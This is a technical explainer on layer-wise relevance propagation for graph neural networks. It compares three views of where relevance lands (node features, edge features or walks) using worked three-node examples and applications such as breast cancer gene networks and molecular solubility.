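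The edge scores were tested by adding up each edge's relevance over all layers, deleting edges in order of that total, and measuring the classifier's performance. Performance fell much faster when the most relevant edges were deleted first than when the least relevant were. This is decent evidence that the ranking contains information about what the classifier uses, but a ranking only slightly better than chance could also pass, and the ranking was not compared with those of other explanation methods. The test also changes the graph, which the explanation holds fixed. Even people who treat the adjacency matrix as part of the model want to know what would happen if an edge were missing.

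### Does LRP ignore the graph?

A common misreading has grown up around this approach. In a survey of explanation methods, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, write that the adjacency matrix counts as part of the model "so that it can be ignored during score distribution". This is true if it means that the matrix gets no score. It is false if it means that the matrix plays no part in working out the scores. (They also attribute this treatment to Baldassarre and Azizpour, who in fact regard edges as inputs.)

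In *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024) review 65 studies that apply graph networks to brain scans. They wrongly state that "LRP does not consider the adjacency matrix in its computations" and present GNN-LRP, which scores walks, as the remedy.

But λ_ij appears in the formula for every share. Even the version of the epsilon rule that Chan and colleagues print divides relevance according to how much one neuron contributes to another, and in a graph layer that contribution includes λ_ij. The matrix therefore helps determine how relevance is divided, although it receives none itself.

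The original three-node network makes this easy to check. Keep the features and the learned weights as they are, and change only the strength of the edge between nodes 2 and 3. LRP-0 then gives:

| λ₂₃ and λ₃₂ | Output | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | −3 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 5.75 | 4 | −2.25 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Halving the edge weight halves node 3's score, and removing the edge reduces the score to zero. Node 3's features are the same in every row of the table, so a method that ignored the graph could not produce these scores.

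Yuan and colleagues make a better objection in their survey, that LRP scores only nodes and not larger structures such as subgraphs and walks. Node 3's score of 8 does combine what reached the output through its own hidden neuron with what went through node 2's. Schwarzenberg and colleagues' edge scores recover some of this detail, which Yuan and colleagues overlook. But these scores are separate totals for each layer, so in a larger network they don't show which flow in one layer continues which flow in the next.

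This view is weakest when the features carry no information, as in the randomly grown graphs of Schnake and colleagues, where every node had the single feature 1. LRP with a fixed matrix would still give these nodes different scores, entirely because of the connections. But it would be odd to attribute the whole output to a set of identical 1s, as LRP would do here.

In brain networks, the nodes are usually regions of the brain, and the edges come from a connectivity table that records how closely the activity of each pair of regions rises and falls together. According to Chan and colleagues, 58.9% of the studies use a region's row of this table as its features, and in 47.4% the adjacency matrix is the same table with the weak values removed. Where a study does both, the connection between regions A and B enters the network twice, once as a feature of each region and once in Λ. With Λ fixed,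 all the relevance goes to the features. The scores then give some information about connections, but they can't separate the effect of a connection as data from its effect as a route for other data.

### Averaging over neighbours

The matrix can be treated as weights in architectures other than the graph convolutional network. Jaume and colleagues did this in a three-layer graph isomorphism network that classifies tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Their graphs average 1,468 nuclei and about 5,100 edges.

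Each layer takes a nucleus's own features, adds the average of its neighbours' features, and sends the sum through a small network of two ordinary layers. The aggregate step multiplies the features by I + Ã, where I is the identity matrix and Ã is the adjacency matrix with each row divided by the node's number of neighbours. So the weight is 1 from a node to itself and 1/n from each of its n neighbours. On the three-node path, the row for node 2 is 1/2, 1, 1/2.

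They treat this matrix as one more fully connected layer and apply z-plus to it. No entry is negative, and the aggregation comes first, so they don't need to move a ReLU. The entries give a nucleus as much weight as all its neighbours together, and they give a neighbour in a dense cluster less weight than one in a sparse cluster.

However, their printed version of z-plus uses the absolute value of each weight, |w|, where the rule calls for the positive part. This is harmless for I + Ã, but the small networks between the aggregate steps have negative weights. There the printed formula amounts to the deliberately poor rule that Bach and colleagues had given as a warning. It could be just a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, it might have contributed to LRP ranking last of the four explanation methods compared.

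### Graph filters with negative entries

The entries of the graph matrix have so far been zero or positive, but they can be negative in the network that Chereda and colleagues worked with.

That network uses the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix without self-connections and D has the degrees on its diagonal. For the three-node path it is:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
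| Node 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Node 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Node 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying by L compares each node with its neighbours. The result is zero if they all have the same value and large if the node stands out. A layer of this network learns a polynomial in L, called a filter:

y = (θ₀ I + θ₁ L + θ₂ L² + …) x

The coefficients θ are the learned weights. Each further power of L extends the filter's reach by one edge. For example, L² has a non-zero entry for nodes 1 and 3, which have no edge between them. In practice, the network uses a rescaled Laplacian and writes the same kind of sum with Chebyshev polynomials, which are numerically convenient.

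The usual program multiplies x by L repeatedly, which is fast because L is mostly zeros, and never forms the matrix in brackets. For LRP, Chereda and colleagues instead multiply everything out into a single matrix of weights between the layer's input nodes and its output nodes. If a layer has several features per node, they build such a matrix for each pair of input and output features and place the matrices that share an output feature side by side. Then they apply z-plus, with a stabiliser of 10⁻¹⁰ in the denominator, and add up the relevance from the different output features. They call the method GLRP, for graph layer-wise relevance propagation.

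It matters that z-plus comes after the multiplication, because the sign of an entry depends on the graph and the coefficients together. Take the hidden values 1, 5 and 3 from the original three-node network and compare two filters. The first is L itself. The second is 3I − L, whose row for node 2 is 1, 1, 1. If the relevance at node 2 equals its value, it divides as follows:

| Filter | Value at node 2 | Rule | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
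|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | LRP-0 | −1 | 10 | −3 |
| L | 6 | Z-plus | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3I − L | 9 | Both | 1 | 5 | 3 |

With the first filter, z-plus removes both neighbours from the explanation, although they lowered the value from 10 to 6. This can't happen in the aggregate step of a graph convolutional network with non-negative activations. Holding the matrix fixed is as easy as before, but the choice of rule now affects which neighbours appear in the explanation.

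This approach uses a lot of memory. A graph with 6,888 nodes, the number in the main experiment, needs a matrix of about 47 million entries for every pair of features.

### Gene networks for individual patients

Chereda and colleagues wanted to know which genes led a network to predict that a breast cancer would spread. They combined ten public datasets into one of 969 patients. In 393 patients, the cancer had spread to distant organs within five years. The other 576 had no such spread, and their last check-up was between five and ten years after the start. The researchers took the graph from a database of known protein interactions, matched it to the 12,179 genes in the data, and kept the largest connected part, which had 6,888 genes.

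They subtracted the data's lowest value from every entry so that z-plus would have no negative inputs. They also left out the usual standardisation, because rescaling each gene separately changes the pattern of activity among neighbouring genes, which might have affected the explanations. The network had two graph layers with 32 filters each, followed by two ordinary hidden layers and a separate output for each of the two predictions.

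In tenfold cross-validation, its accuracy was 76.07% and its AUC was 82.57, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A standard random forest baseline without the protein network reached 74.23% and 81.27. The gap is about the size of the standard errors, so the graph helped a little at most.

They first checked the method on two easier problems. On handwritten digits, with each image treated as a graph of neighbouring pixels, the heatmaps resembled those from an ordinary image network but covered more of each digit. On blood vessel cells with and without an inflammatory protein called TNFα, the method picked out 168 genes across eight test samples, 105 of them in all eight. The selection overlapped significantly with a group of genes that other researchers had linked to the protein by a different method.

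For the cancer data, they retrained the network on 872 patients and explained its predictions for the other 97. For each patient they took the 140 genes with the highest relevance, mainly because larger networks were hard to display, and drew the known interactions among them. Some genes came up again and again:

| Gene | Patients without spread (58) | Patients with spread (39) |
|---|---|---|
| EEF1A1 | 58 | 39 |
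| VIM | 46 | 30 |
| FN1 | 43 | 22 |
| ESR1 | 28 | 10 |

Earlier research links all four genes to breast cancer. But EEF1A1 appears for every patient and VIM for nearly the same proportion of both groups (79% and 77%), so their presence can't explain why the network made different predictions. ESR1, the gene for the oestrogen receptor, separates the groups better, appearing for 48% and 26%.

They then examined four patients. ESR1 appeared in the networks of both patients with the luminal A subtype, which is typically sensitive to oestrogen. For one of them, a search of known drug targets returned ESR1, which is consistent with the hormone therapy such patients normally receive. EGFR, a gene often associated with the more aggressive basal-like subtype, appeared in the network of a patient with that subtype. The networks also varied between patients in ways that a single gene list would not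 show. In 18 of the 33 largest signalling pathways, a typical pair of patients differed in at least a third of the pathway genes in their networks.

VIM was more relevant and far more active in the two patients whose cancer spread. Chereda and colleagues connect this with VIM's known role in helping cancer cells move. That may be right, but z-plus would tend to produce the same pattern, because a gene's share of relevance is proportional to its activity times a positive weight. If the rest of the network behaves the same way, a more active gene gets more relevance. A gene at the bottom of the scale has an input of 0 and can't receive any relevance, even if its inactivity is what matters biologically. They had no laboratory experiments to confirm the role of the genes they found.

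When they shuffled the genes among the positions in the protein network, the classifier performed just as well in this test with standardised data. Each filter covers seven steps, and any two proteins are fewer than six steps apart, so they suspect that the arrangement hardly matters. If the classifier doesn't need the true interactions, a connected group of relevant genes is weak evidence that it has discovered a biological mechanism. Explanations from a classifier trained on the shuffled graph would help test this. If its top genes also formed connected groups in that graph, the connectedness would come from the filters.

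They did not use GNN-LRP, which they considered unsuitable because all their patients share one graph. That claim seems too strong, since a shared graph has walks like any other, and their scores would differ between patients. The better reason is probably the enormous number of walks, given thousands of genes and filters that reach seven steps.

### Are the selected genes stable?

Gene lists for predicting the course of breast cancer have often disagreed with one another. If a method picks different genes whenever the set of patients changes, its lists are of little use for finding drug targets. *Stability of feature selection utilizing Graph Convolutional Neural Network* (Chereda, Leha and Beißbarth) studies this problem. *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks for analyses of molecular subnetworks* (Chereda, 2022) compares LRP with several other ways of selecting genes,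 including SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect on the prediction when it joins different combinations of other features.

LRP gave the most stable gene selections of all the methods. Its networks for individual patients were also easier to interpret biologically because they were much more connected than SHAP's, which consisted mainly of single genes. However, the classifier depended more on the genes SHAP selected, which had higher permutation importance (the drop in performance when a gene's values are shuffled among patients).

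Part of LRP's stability may come from the fixed graph. The same matrix spreads relevance in the same way for every patient, so a gene could repeatedly rank high just because of its position in the graph. Some evidence suggests that having many connections does not give a gene this advantage. Higgins and colleagues, who also pass relevance back to the genes through a fixed protein network, scored every gene by how much relevance lay in its neighbourhood. A gene's number of connections explained less than 0.1% of the variance in these scores. They used the epsilon rule and a different architecture, so the result may not carry over to GLRP.

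Higgins and colleagues' biological findings were less encouraging than those of Chereda and colleagues. They trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer in a dataset of 1,222 samples and checked whether relevance was concentrated around four well-known cancer genes. The concentration was 1.6 to 2.9 times the background level with LRP, and 4.4 to 11.2 times with integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The top 100 genes from LRP pointed mostly to the breakdown of drugs and other foreign substances, which has no obvious connection with breast cancer. Higgins and colleagues also tuned a weighted combination of methods to rank the four cancer genes as high as possible, and the best weight for LRP was zero.

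GLRP has since been used beyond breast cancer. *Adaptation of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and graph layer-wise relevance propagation* describes a version for another software library and its use on gene activity in colorectal cancer.

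## View two: edges are inputs and receive relevance

Without their hydrogen atoms, which chemists often leave out of drawings, ethane, ethene and ethyne have the same graph of two carbon atoms joined by an edge. The bond is single in ethane, double in ethene and triple in ethyne. A network that receives only atom types and bond types can distinguish these molecules only by bond type, so an explanation that scores only atoms would leave out that difference.

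The case for letting some of the relevance end on edges is strongest when edges carry measured data, such as a bond type, a distance or the kind of contact between two people. It is weaker when the analyst created the edges with a rule of thumb, as with those between neighbouring nuclei in the tissue graphs of Jaume and colleagues.

This is hard to do in a graph convolutional network because the entry λ_ij multiplies the features. A contribution of 2 · 3 = 6 becomes zero if either factor is zero, so the whole 6 can be attributed equally well to either factor. Gradient × input assigns the full 6 to both. In the three-node example, it assigns 9 to the node features and another 18 to the entries of Λ (9 for each layer), although the output is 9.

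Baldassarre and Azizpour work with networks that don't have this problem, because edge features enter by addition.

### Separate updates for edges, nodes and the graph

Their networks follow a general design that Battaglia and colleagues published in 2018. Each edge has a list of features, as each node does, and so can the graph as a whole. A layer updates them in this order:

edge: e′ = φᵉ(e, v_sender, v_receiver, u)

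node: v′ = φᵛ(combined e′ of its edges, v, u)

graph: u′ = φᵘ(combined e′ of all edges, combined v′ of all nodes, u)

Here e, v and u are the features of an edge, a node and the whole graph. Each φ is a linear transformation followed by ReLU, with its own learned weights. To combine several edges or nodes, the network takes their sum, mean or maximum. The layer changes the features but never adds or removes an edge.

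Take one hidden neuron b in the edge update. Write e_a, s_a and r_a for the features of the edge, its sender and its receiver, and p_ab, q_ab and t_ab for the corresponding weights. Without graph-level features, the weighted sum is

z_b = Σ_a e_a · p_ab + Σ_a s_a · q_ab + Σ_a r_a · t_ab

and LRP-0 gives each feature its usual share:

edge feature a: (e_a · p_ab / z_b) · R_b

sender feature a: (s_a · q_ab / z_b) · R_b

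receiver feature a: (r_a · t_ab / z_b) · R_b

The edge update is an ordinary neuron whose inputs come from the edge, its sender and its receiver, so the conservation proof carries over unchanged. In a network with several layers, the edge's portion of the relevance continues down through that edge's earlier updates until it reaches the input, and the sender's and receiver's portions continue through the updates of those nodes.

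Relevance can take many routes through such a network. To avoid programming each one by hand, Baldassarre and Azizpour used the record of forward operations that PyTorch normally keeps for calculating derivatives, and replaced each operation's derivative with a propagation rule.

### An edge update in numbers

This example uses the same three-node path and node features but a different network. The edge from node 1 to node 2 has a feature of 1, and the edge from node 3 to node 2 has a feature of −1. The edge update weights the sender's features by 2 and −1, as before, adds the edge feature and applies ReLU. It does not depend on the receiver.

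| Edge | From the sender | From the edge feature | Updated edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 → 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The node update at node 2 adds the two updated edges to node 2's own weighted features, which come to −1. The output is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

In the backward pass, LRP-0 gives each updated edge a relevance of 3 and node 2 a relevance of −1. The first edge passes 2 to node 1 and leaves 1 on its own feature. The second passes 4 to node 3 and leaves −1 on its own feature. The node scores are 2, −1 and 4, the edge scores are 1 and −1, and all five add up to 5. The two updated edges have the same value, but only the second combines a large positive contribution from the sending node with a negative contribution from the edge feature.

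### Who infects whom

Baldassarre and Azizpour's first experiment used their toy epidemic. They wrote the infection rules themselves, so they knew the true cause of every case. The network had to predict everyone's state after one step.

Each person had four features: sick or healthy, immune or not, and two that carried no information. Each directed edge had one feature for whether the contact was virtual or real and one uninformative feature. A good explanation should give the uninformative features no importance. The network had one graph layer and was trained on 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people. The validation and test graphs had up to 60 people, with different proportions of sick and immune people.

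They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, so it concentrates on features that raise the output. For the infected person described earlier, it identified the sick neighbour but assigned very little importance to the contact between them.

Edge scores are most useful for explaining the result for person 13, who stays healthy despite having a sick neighbour. LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness, and negative relevance to their virtual contact and to the healthy initial states of person 13 and a second neighbour. A single score for the sick neighbour's influence would have mixed the neighbour's sickness with the virtual contact that kept it from spreading.

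Person 4 stayed healthy because they were immune. LRP attributed most of the negative output to that person's own features, with weak positive contributions from the neighbours. Sensitivity analysis also identified the immunity, through a negative derivative. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so it highlighted a sick neighbour instead, which doesn't explain why person 4 stayed healthy.

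Baldassarre and Azizpour conclude that LRP comes closer to how a person would describe cause and effect. They judged this by looking at selected cases and did not score the methods over the whole test set. (In some of these cases every method named only one of two sick neighbours, because the network took a maximum over them.)

LRP and sensitivity analysis also differ less than they seem to. With the rule they used, LRP is equivalent to gradient × input, even with biases, provided each bias is assigned its own share of the relevance. Their yes-or-no features are all 1 or −1, so multiplying a derivative by one of them can change its sign but not its size. These features are therefore equally important under both methods. For the infected person who began healthy, the derivative for "sick" was positive and the feature was −1, so LRP gave a negative score.

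The sign is still useful because it shows whether the feature's actual value counted for or against the prediction. But in this experiment, the sign is all that LRP adds to the plain derivatives for the informative features. The detailed figures for sensitivity analysis keep the sign of the derivative, which the usual squared version loses.

### Why −1 and +1

Baldassarre and Azizpour's choice of −1 rather than 0 for "no" matters for edges too. LRP assigns no relevance to an input of 0, so if "no" were coded as 0, the "virtual" feature of a real contact could never receive relevance for an infection. They write only that the coding "facilitates the propagation of relevance". Sensitivity analysis doesn't need this coding because a derivative can be large even when the input is 0.

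The coding also affects the scores in a less welcome way. Consider a neuron that computes 1 + 4x, where x is 1 for a sick person and 0 for a healthy one. If we code healthy as −1 instead, the neuron 3 + 2x does exactly the same job:

| Person | Neuron | Value | Share of x | Share of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, coded 0 | 1 + 4x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, coded −1 | 3 + 2x | 1 | −2 | 3 |
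| Sick, coded 1 | 1 + 4x | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sick, coded 1 | 3 + 2x | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Neither division is wrong. LRP measures contributions relative to an input of zero, and the meaning of zero depends on the coding. With 0 and 1, zero means "healthy", while with −1 and 1 it means the midpoint between healthy and sick, which doesn't correspond to any actual person. I would be cautious about comparing the sizes of scores between features with different codings.

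### The printed rule and the program

As written, the epsilon formula in the paper's appendix is the z-plus rule with a stabiliser. In the small example above, it would give node scores of 5/3, 0 and 5/2, and edge scores of 5/6 and 0.

The negative scores in the paper's figures already suggested a misprint, and the program released with the paper confirms it, because it uses the ordinary epsilon rule with signed contributions. The program's ε is so small that the results are in practice those of LRP-0.

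### What makes a molecule dissolve

The second experiment used about 1,000 organic molecules with measured solubility in water. Each atom's features were its type, its number of bonds, its number of hydrogens and its implicit valence (the number of hydrogens the notation leaves unstated). Each bond's features were its type, whether it was conjugated (part of a chain of alternating single and double bonds) and whether it lay in a ring. The networks had three to five hidden graph layers and predicted the logarithm of the solubility, in moles per litre. Their accuracy was comparable to what Duvenaud and colleagues had achieved on the same data.

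Here the model predicts a quantity rather than a class, so a score measures how far a feature raises or lowers the predicted value. LRP gave positive relevance to the OH groups on the outside of molecules, which are known to help molecules dissolve, and negative relevance to central carbons and non-polar aromatic rings. Duvenaud and colleagues had found similar patterns, but only by inspecting high-scoring predictions by hand.

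For 4-hexylresorcinol, the network predicted −2.59 and the measured value was −2.54. LRP assigned negative relevance to the molecule's long hydrocarbon chain and positive relevance to its two OH groups, which agrees with textbook chemistry. For glucose, the network predicted 0.74 and the measured value was 0.67. The largest negative contribution came from the oxygen atom inside the ring.

Baldassarre and Azizpour display these scores separately for each feature. In a photograph it makes sense to add up the scores of a pixel's three colours, but an atom's type and its number of hydrogens mean different things, and their scores can cancel when added.

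The experiment gives less evidence on whether bonds need scores of their own, because its findings mostly concern atoms and groups of atoms. An atom's features also include its number of bonds, so some of the relevance that might have gone to bonds can end up on atoms. The experiment did not include sensitivity analysis or guided backpropagation.

Checking such an explanation is harder than for an image, where one can grey out the most relevant pixels and see whether the prediction changes. Removing an atom can leave an invalid molecule, so they altered one molecule by hand, using LRP to choose where. They turned single bonds between carbon and oxygen into double bonds and then removed oxygen atoms, keeping the molecule valid at each step, and the predicted solubility fell.

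That is a reasonable sanity check but a weak test. It covers one molecule, which they call a trivial example, and anyone who knows some chemistry would have expected oxygen to matter. They made no similar changes to low-relevance parts for comparison.

### Edges without features

Many graphs record only whether an edge exists. Baldassarre and Azizpour acknowledge that their approach fails on these graphs, because no relevance can reach an edge that has no features, even though the connection itself carries information.

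Suppose neither edge in the small example has features. The updated edges are then 2 and 4, the output is still 5, and LRP assigns all of it to the nodes, as 2, −1 and 4. Deleting the edge from node 3 to node 2 would reduce the output from 5 to 1. The edge therefore affects the output, but it has no number of its own to which LRP could assign a score.

They say that the same happens when all edges have identical features, but that isn't quite right. If both edges have the feature 1, the updated edges are 3 and 5, the output is 7, and each edge receives a relevance of 1. But this score is no better than zero as a measure of the connection's importance. Both edges have the same score, although deleting the edge from node 3 would now lower the output by 5 and deleting the one from node 1 would lower it by 3.

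They propose looking at the relevance before it reaches the input, and they illustrate the idea with a diagram but report no experiment on it. In the version without edge features, the updated edges hold relevances of 2 and 4 just before passing them to nodes 1 and 3. Collecting these amounts over all the layers would show which connections the relevance crossed, much like the carried relevance that Schwarzenberg and colleagues draw on their sentence graphs.

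This would probably give more useful edge scores, but it no longer treats edges as inputs. The edge from node 3 passes its relevance of 4 on to node 3, where the same 4 becomes the node's score.

### Structures in three dimensions

Some networks take as input the positions of atoms as well as their types and bonds. The data on an edge then include the distance and direction from one atom to the other. Rotating the molecule should leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces on its atoms with it. A network whose predictions behave this way is called equivariant.

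Tang (2025), in *A Complete Guide to Spherical Equivariant Graph Transformers*, describes one large family of these networks, in which node and edge features are spherical tensors, lists of numbers that change in a fixed way when the molecule rotates. Spherical harmonics, a set of functions on the sphere, turn a direction into such a list. The network then combines tensors using a tensor product, which multiplies their components in pairs and sums the results with fixed coefficients.

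So the geometry multiplies the features, and the problem with λ_ij returns. Deep Taylor decomposition, the framework of Montavon and colleagues, does not settle it by itself. Suppose a feature of 3 meets a geometric factor of 2, and the product is 6. The shares depend on the reference point:

| Reference point (feature, geometry) | Share of the feature | Share of the geometry |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 6 | 0 |
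| (3, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

All the relevance is lost in the last row because both slopes are zero at that point. Averaging the first two rows would give each factor 3 and conserve the total, but averaging is a further choice.

A second problem is that applying z-plus to each component separately could make an atom's relevance depend on the molecule's orientation. For example, multiplying the vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1) component by component gives contributions of 2 and −1, which sum to 1. If both vectors are rotated together until the second one points along the first axis, the contributions become 1 and 0. The sum is still 1, but the positive part has dropped from 2 to 1.

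In *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed EquiGX, a method for explaining spherical equivariant networks. They use deep Taylor decomposition to derive propagation rules, then pass the prediction score back through each layer to the input, so that the explanation also covers positions and geometric features. They argue that other explanation methods mostly target graphs without positions, and either adapt poorly to equivariant networks or handle positional data badly.

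Ling and colleagues tested EquiGX on synthetic and real-world datasets and report that it identified critical geometric structures and outperformed the alternative methods. This is good evidence that relevance propagation can work on three-dimensional data, but weaker evidence for any particular split between features and geometry. In the product above, giving all 6 to the feature or all 6 to the geometry would highlight the same part of the molecule.

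## View three: the graph is the input and relevance belongs to walks

Node 3 in the three-node example has an LRP-0 score of 8. Half of this passes through node 3's own hidden neuron and half through node 2's, but the score would still be 8 if all of it passed through one of them. Schnake and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal article 2022) regard this as a general weakness of node scores. A high score may mean that a node matters by itself or because of the nodes around it. The score is also assigned to the node only in the first layer, although every node takes part again in each later layer.

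Schnake and colleagues blame the choice of input. They see the graph matrix Λ as the true input of a graph network, so they think an explanation should divide the output among the connections. It can't do this one entry at a time, because each product of two entries would be counted twice, which is how gradient × input reached its total of 18. They therefore assign relevance to each product as a whole.

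### The output as a polynomial in Λ

In the example, multiplying each node's features by the first-layer weights gives 2, −1 and 4 for nodes 1, 2 and 3. Now leave the entries of Λ as symbols, with λ_ij for the connection from node j to node i. As long as every hidden value is positive, ReLU changes nothing, and the output at node 2 is

f = λ₂₁ · (2λ₁₁ − λ₁₂) + λ₂₂ · (2λ₂₁ − λ₂₂ + 4λ₂₃) + λ₂₃ · (4λ₃₃ − λ₃₂)

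Each bracket is one hidden value. Multiplying out gives seven terms, and each contains two entries of Λ, one from each layer. A network with T graph layers has T entries of Λ in every term, so its output is a polynomial of degree T in those entries.

It is only a piecewise polynomial, because the formula changes when a neuron switches on or off. If we cut the edge between nodes 2 and 3 by setting λ₂₃ and λ₃₂ to zero, the formula gives 2, which is the network's actual output. If we cut both edges, the formula gives −1, but the actual output is 0 because node 2's hidden neuron has switched off.

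Schnake and colleagues' Proposition 1 turns this polynomial into a division of the output. It requires every combine step and the readout to be piecewise linear. They must also be positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Then

f(Λ) = Σ_B R_B

R_B = (1 / α_B!) · (∂ᵀf / ∂λ_E₁ … ∂λ_E_T) · λ_E₁ · … · λ_E_T

Here B is a collection of T edges, E₁ to E_T, called a bag of edges, which may include repeats. The derivative has order T, and the factor α_B! corrects for repeated edges. For example, the term −λ₂₂² has a second derivative of −2, and dividing by 2! gives the correct score of −1.

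The proof uses a Taylor expansion around sΛ, a scaled-down copy of the graph matrix. Multiplying all entries by a positive number s multiplies the output by sᵀ and switches no neuron on or off, so the same polynomial holds all the way from Λ down towards zero. Derivatives of an order below T still contain entries of sΛ, so they vanish as s approaches 0. Derivatives of an order above T are zero because the polynomial has degree T. Only the terms of order T are left. For the example, the expansion gives:

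| s | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 1.62 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

(The reference point has to approach zero without reaching it. At zero, every ReLU sits at its kink and has no derivative.)

ReLU layers without biases meet the conditions, and so do readouts that sum, average or take the maximum. Layers with biases do not, because a bias adds terms that contain fewer than T entries of Λ.

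The entries in the polynomial are those of the matrix the network uses. With degree normalisation, deleting an edge changes the degrees of two nodes and so alters several entries. A bag's score then doesn't correspond exactly to edges in the original graph.

### From bags of edges to walks

A bag doesn't record the order of its edges. Suppose the example network added up the final values of all three nodes, which are 6, 9 and 8. The edge between nodes 1 and 2 and node 2's self-connection would then form two routes. Information could move from node 1 to node 2 and stay there, contributing 2, or stay at node 2 and then move to node 1, contributing −1. The bag's score would be the sum of these contributions, 1, which doesn't show how much each route contributed.

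Schnake and colleagues separate such routes by giving each layer its own copy of Λ. Every term then has exactly one entry from each copy, and it can be non-zero only if the edges join end to end to form a walk. They state in Proposition 2 that the scores of all walks in a bag add up to the bag's score, so walks lose none of the information in the bags. They also show there that a walk's score can be computed layer by layer with T first derivatives instead of one derivative of order T, which would be hard to compute in a large network.

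For the walk (3, 2, 2), read from input to output, the derivative of the output with respect to the second layer's λ₂₂ is node 2's hidden value, 5. Multiplying by λ₂₂ = 1 leaves 5. In terms of the first layer's entries, this value is 2λ₂₁ − λ₂₂ + 4λ₂₃. Its derivative with respect to λ₂₃ is 4, and multiplying by λ₂₃ = 1 gives the walk's score of 4.

They call this procedure GNN-GI because it nests one gradient × input calculation inside another. They use it only as a baseline. In deep networks the gradients become noisy, and biases can leave a large part of the output unassigned. GNN-LRP replaces each gradient × input step with an LRP step.

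### The rule for a graph convolutional layer

Ordinary LRP collects a node's relevance from every node that it feeds. To score a walk, we collect it only from the next node on that walk. Suppose the walk goes from node j to node i and then through some further nodes, the "rest". Write R_ib(rest) for the relevance that neuron b of node i has received along the rest of the walk. Feature a of node j then receives

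R_ja(i, rest) = Σ_b (λ_ij · h_ja · v_ab / S_ib) · R_ib(rest)

where v_ab is the strengthened weight of the gamma rule. The fraction is the same as in ordinary LRP, and its denominator S_ib still covers all nodes that feed node i. Only the outer sum differs. It runs over the neurons of node i alone, while ordinary LRP also sums over all receiving nodes. At the input, adding up over the features a gives the walk's score.

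To derive this rule, Schnake and colleagues reverse the usual roles of activations and connections. The entries of Λ become the layer's inputs, and the products h_ja · w_ab act as their weights:

h_ib = ReLU(Σ_j Σ_a λ_ij · (h_ja · w_ab))

The derivation assumes that the neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor, R_ib(rest) = h_ib · c_ib, and treats c_ib as constant. The gamma rule then multiplies every positive product h_ja · w_ab by 1 + γ. Since activations are non-negative, this is the same as replacing w_ab with a strengthened weight v_ab, so the numerator is λ_ij · h_ja · v_ab. Because λ_ij leads only to node i, it can collect relevance only from node i's neurons.

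For the argument to continue in the layer below, the result must again be an activation times a factor. It is:

R_ja(i, rest) = h_ja · c_ja

c_ja = Σ_b λ_ij · v_ab · (h_ib / S_ib) · c_ib

The new factor depends on the activations only through sums and c_ib, so the derivation also treats it as roughly constant and repeats the argument one layer down.

This induction works only if the connections are split. A single entry λ_ij joins all neurons of node j to all neurons of node i, and the derivation treats it as many separate connections of equal value, one for each pair of neurons. Suppose node j has two neurons that contribute 6 and −1 to neuron b, and γ = 1. With split connections, the contributions become 12 and −1, which total 11. With a single connection, the contributions are first summed to 5, which the gamma rule doubles to 10. This 10 belongs to node j as a whole, but the next step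 down needs a separate relevance for each of its neurons. Another rule could divide the 10 among them, but the derivation doesn't provide one.

Proposition 1 supports the walk scores only when γ = 0, because the scores are then exactly the terms of the polynomial. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that GNN-LRP in general has no such closed form. For positive γ they rely on deep Taylor decomposition, which treats the factors as approximately constant. The mathematical basis for the claim that the graph is the input is therefore firm for LRP-0 but looser for the version they recommend.

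### The seven walks of the example

The three-node example has seven walks when the output is read at node 2. The sequences (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2) are missing because no edge joins nodes 1 and 3.

| Walk | Term of the polynomial | LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 2 · λ₂₁ · λ₁₁ | 2 | 1.33 |
| (2, 1, 2) | −λ₂₁ · λ₁₂ | −1 | −0.33 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 · λ₂₂ · λ₂₁ | 2 | 1.82 |
| (2, 2, 2) | −λ₂₂ · λ₂₂ | −1 | −0.45 |
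| (3, 2, 2) | 4 · λ₂₂ · λ₂₃ | 4 | 3.64 |
| (2, 3, 2) | −λ₂₃ · λ₃₂ | −1 | −0.43 |
| (3, 3, 2) | 4 · λ₂₃ · λ₃₃ | 4 | 3.43 |
| Sum | | 9 | 9 |

(The last sum uses unrounded scores.)

Summing the LRP-0 scores by first node gives 2 + 2 = 4 for node 1, −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for node 2 and 4 + 4 = 8 for node 3. These are the same node scores that LRP-0 gave when we treated the matrix as part of the model. Summing the scores by middle node gives the hidden relevances 1, 5 and 3.

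Xiong and colleagues write each walk's score as a product of propagation fractions, one per layer, times the relevance at the top. Summing these scores over all walks that start at the same input therefore gives the same result as ordinary LRP, which sums layer by layer. Their argument doesn't depend on how the fractions are defined, so it covers the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules.

Treating the graph as the input therefore refines the node scores without contradicting them. The walk (3, 3, 2) has a relevance of 4, which is the product of node 3's weighted features and two entries of Λ. One view assigns this relevance to the features and the other to the two connections, but the totals are the same. GNN-LRP's scores still depend on the features. If node 3's features doubled, both walks that start there would go from 4 to 8.

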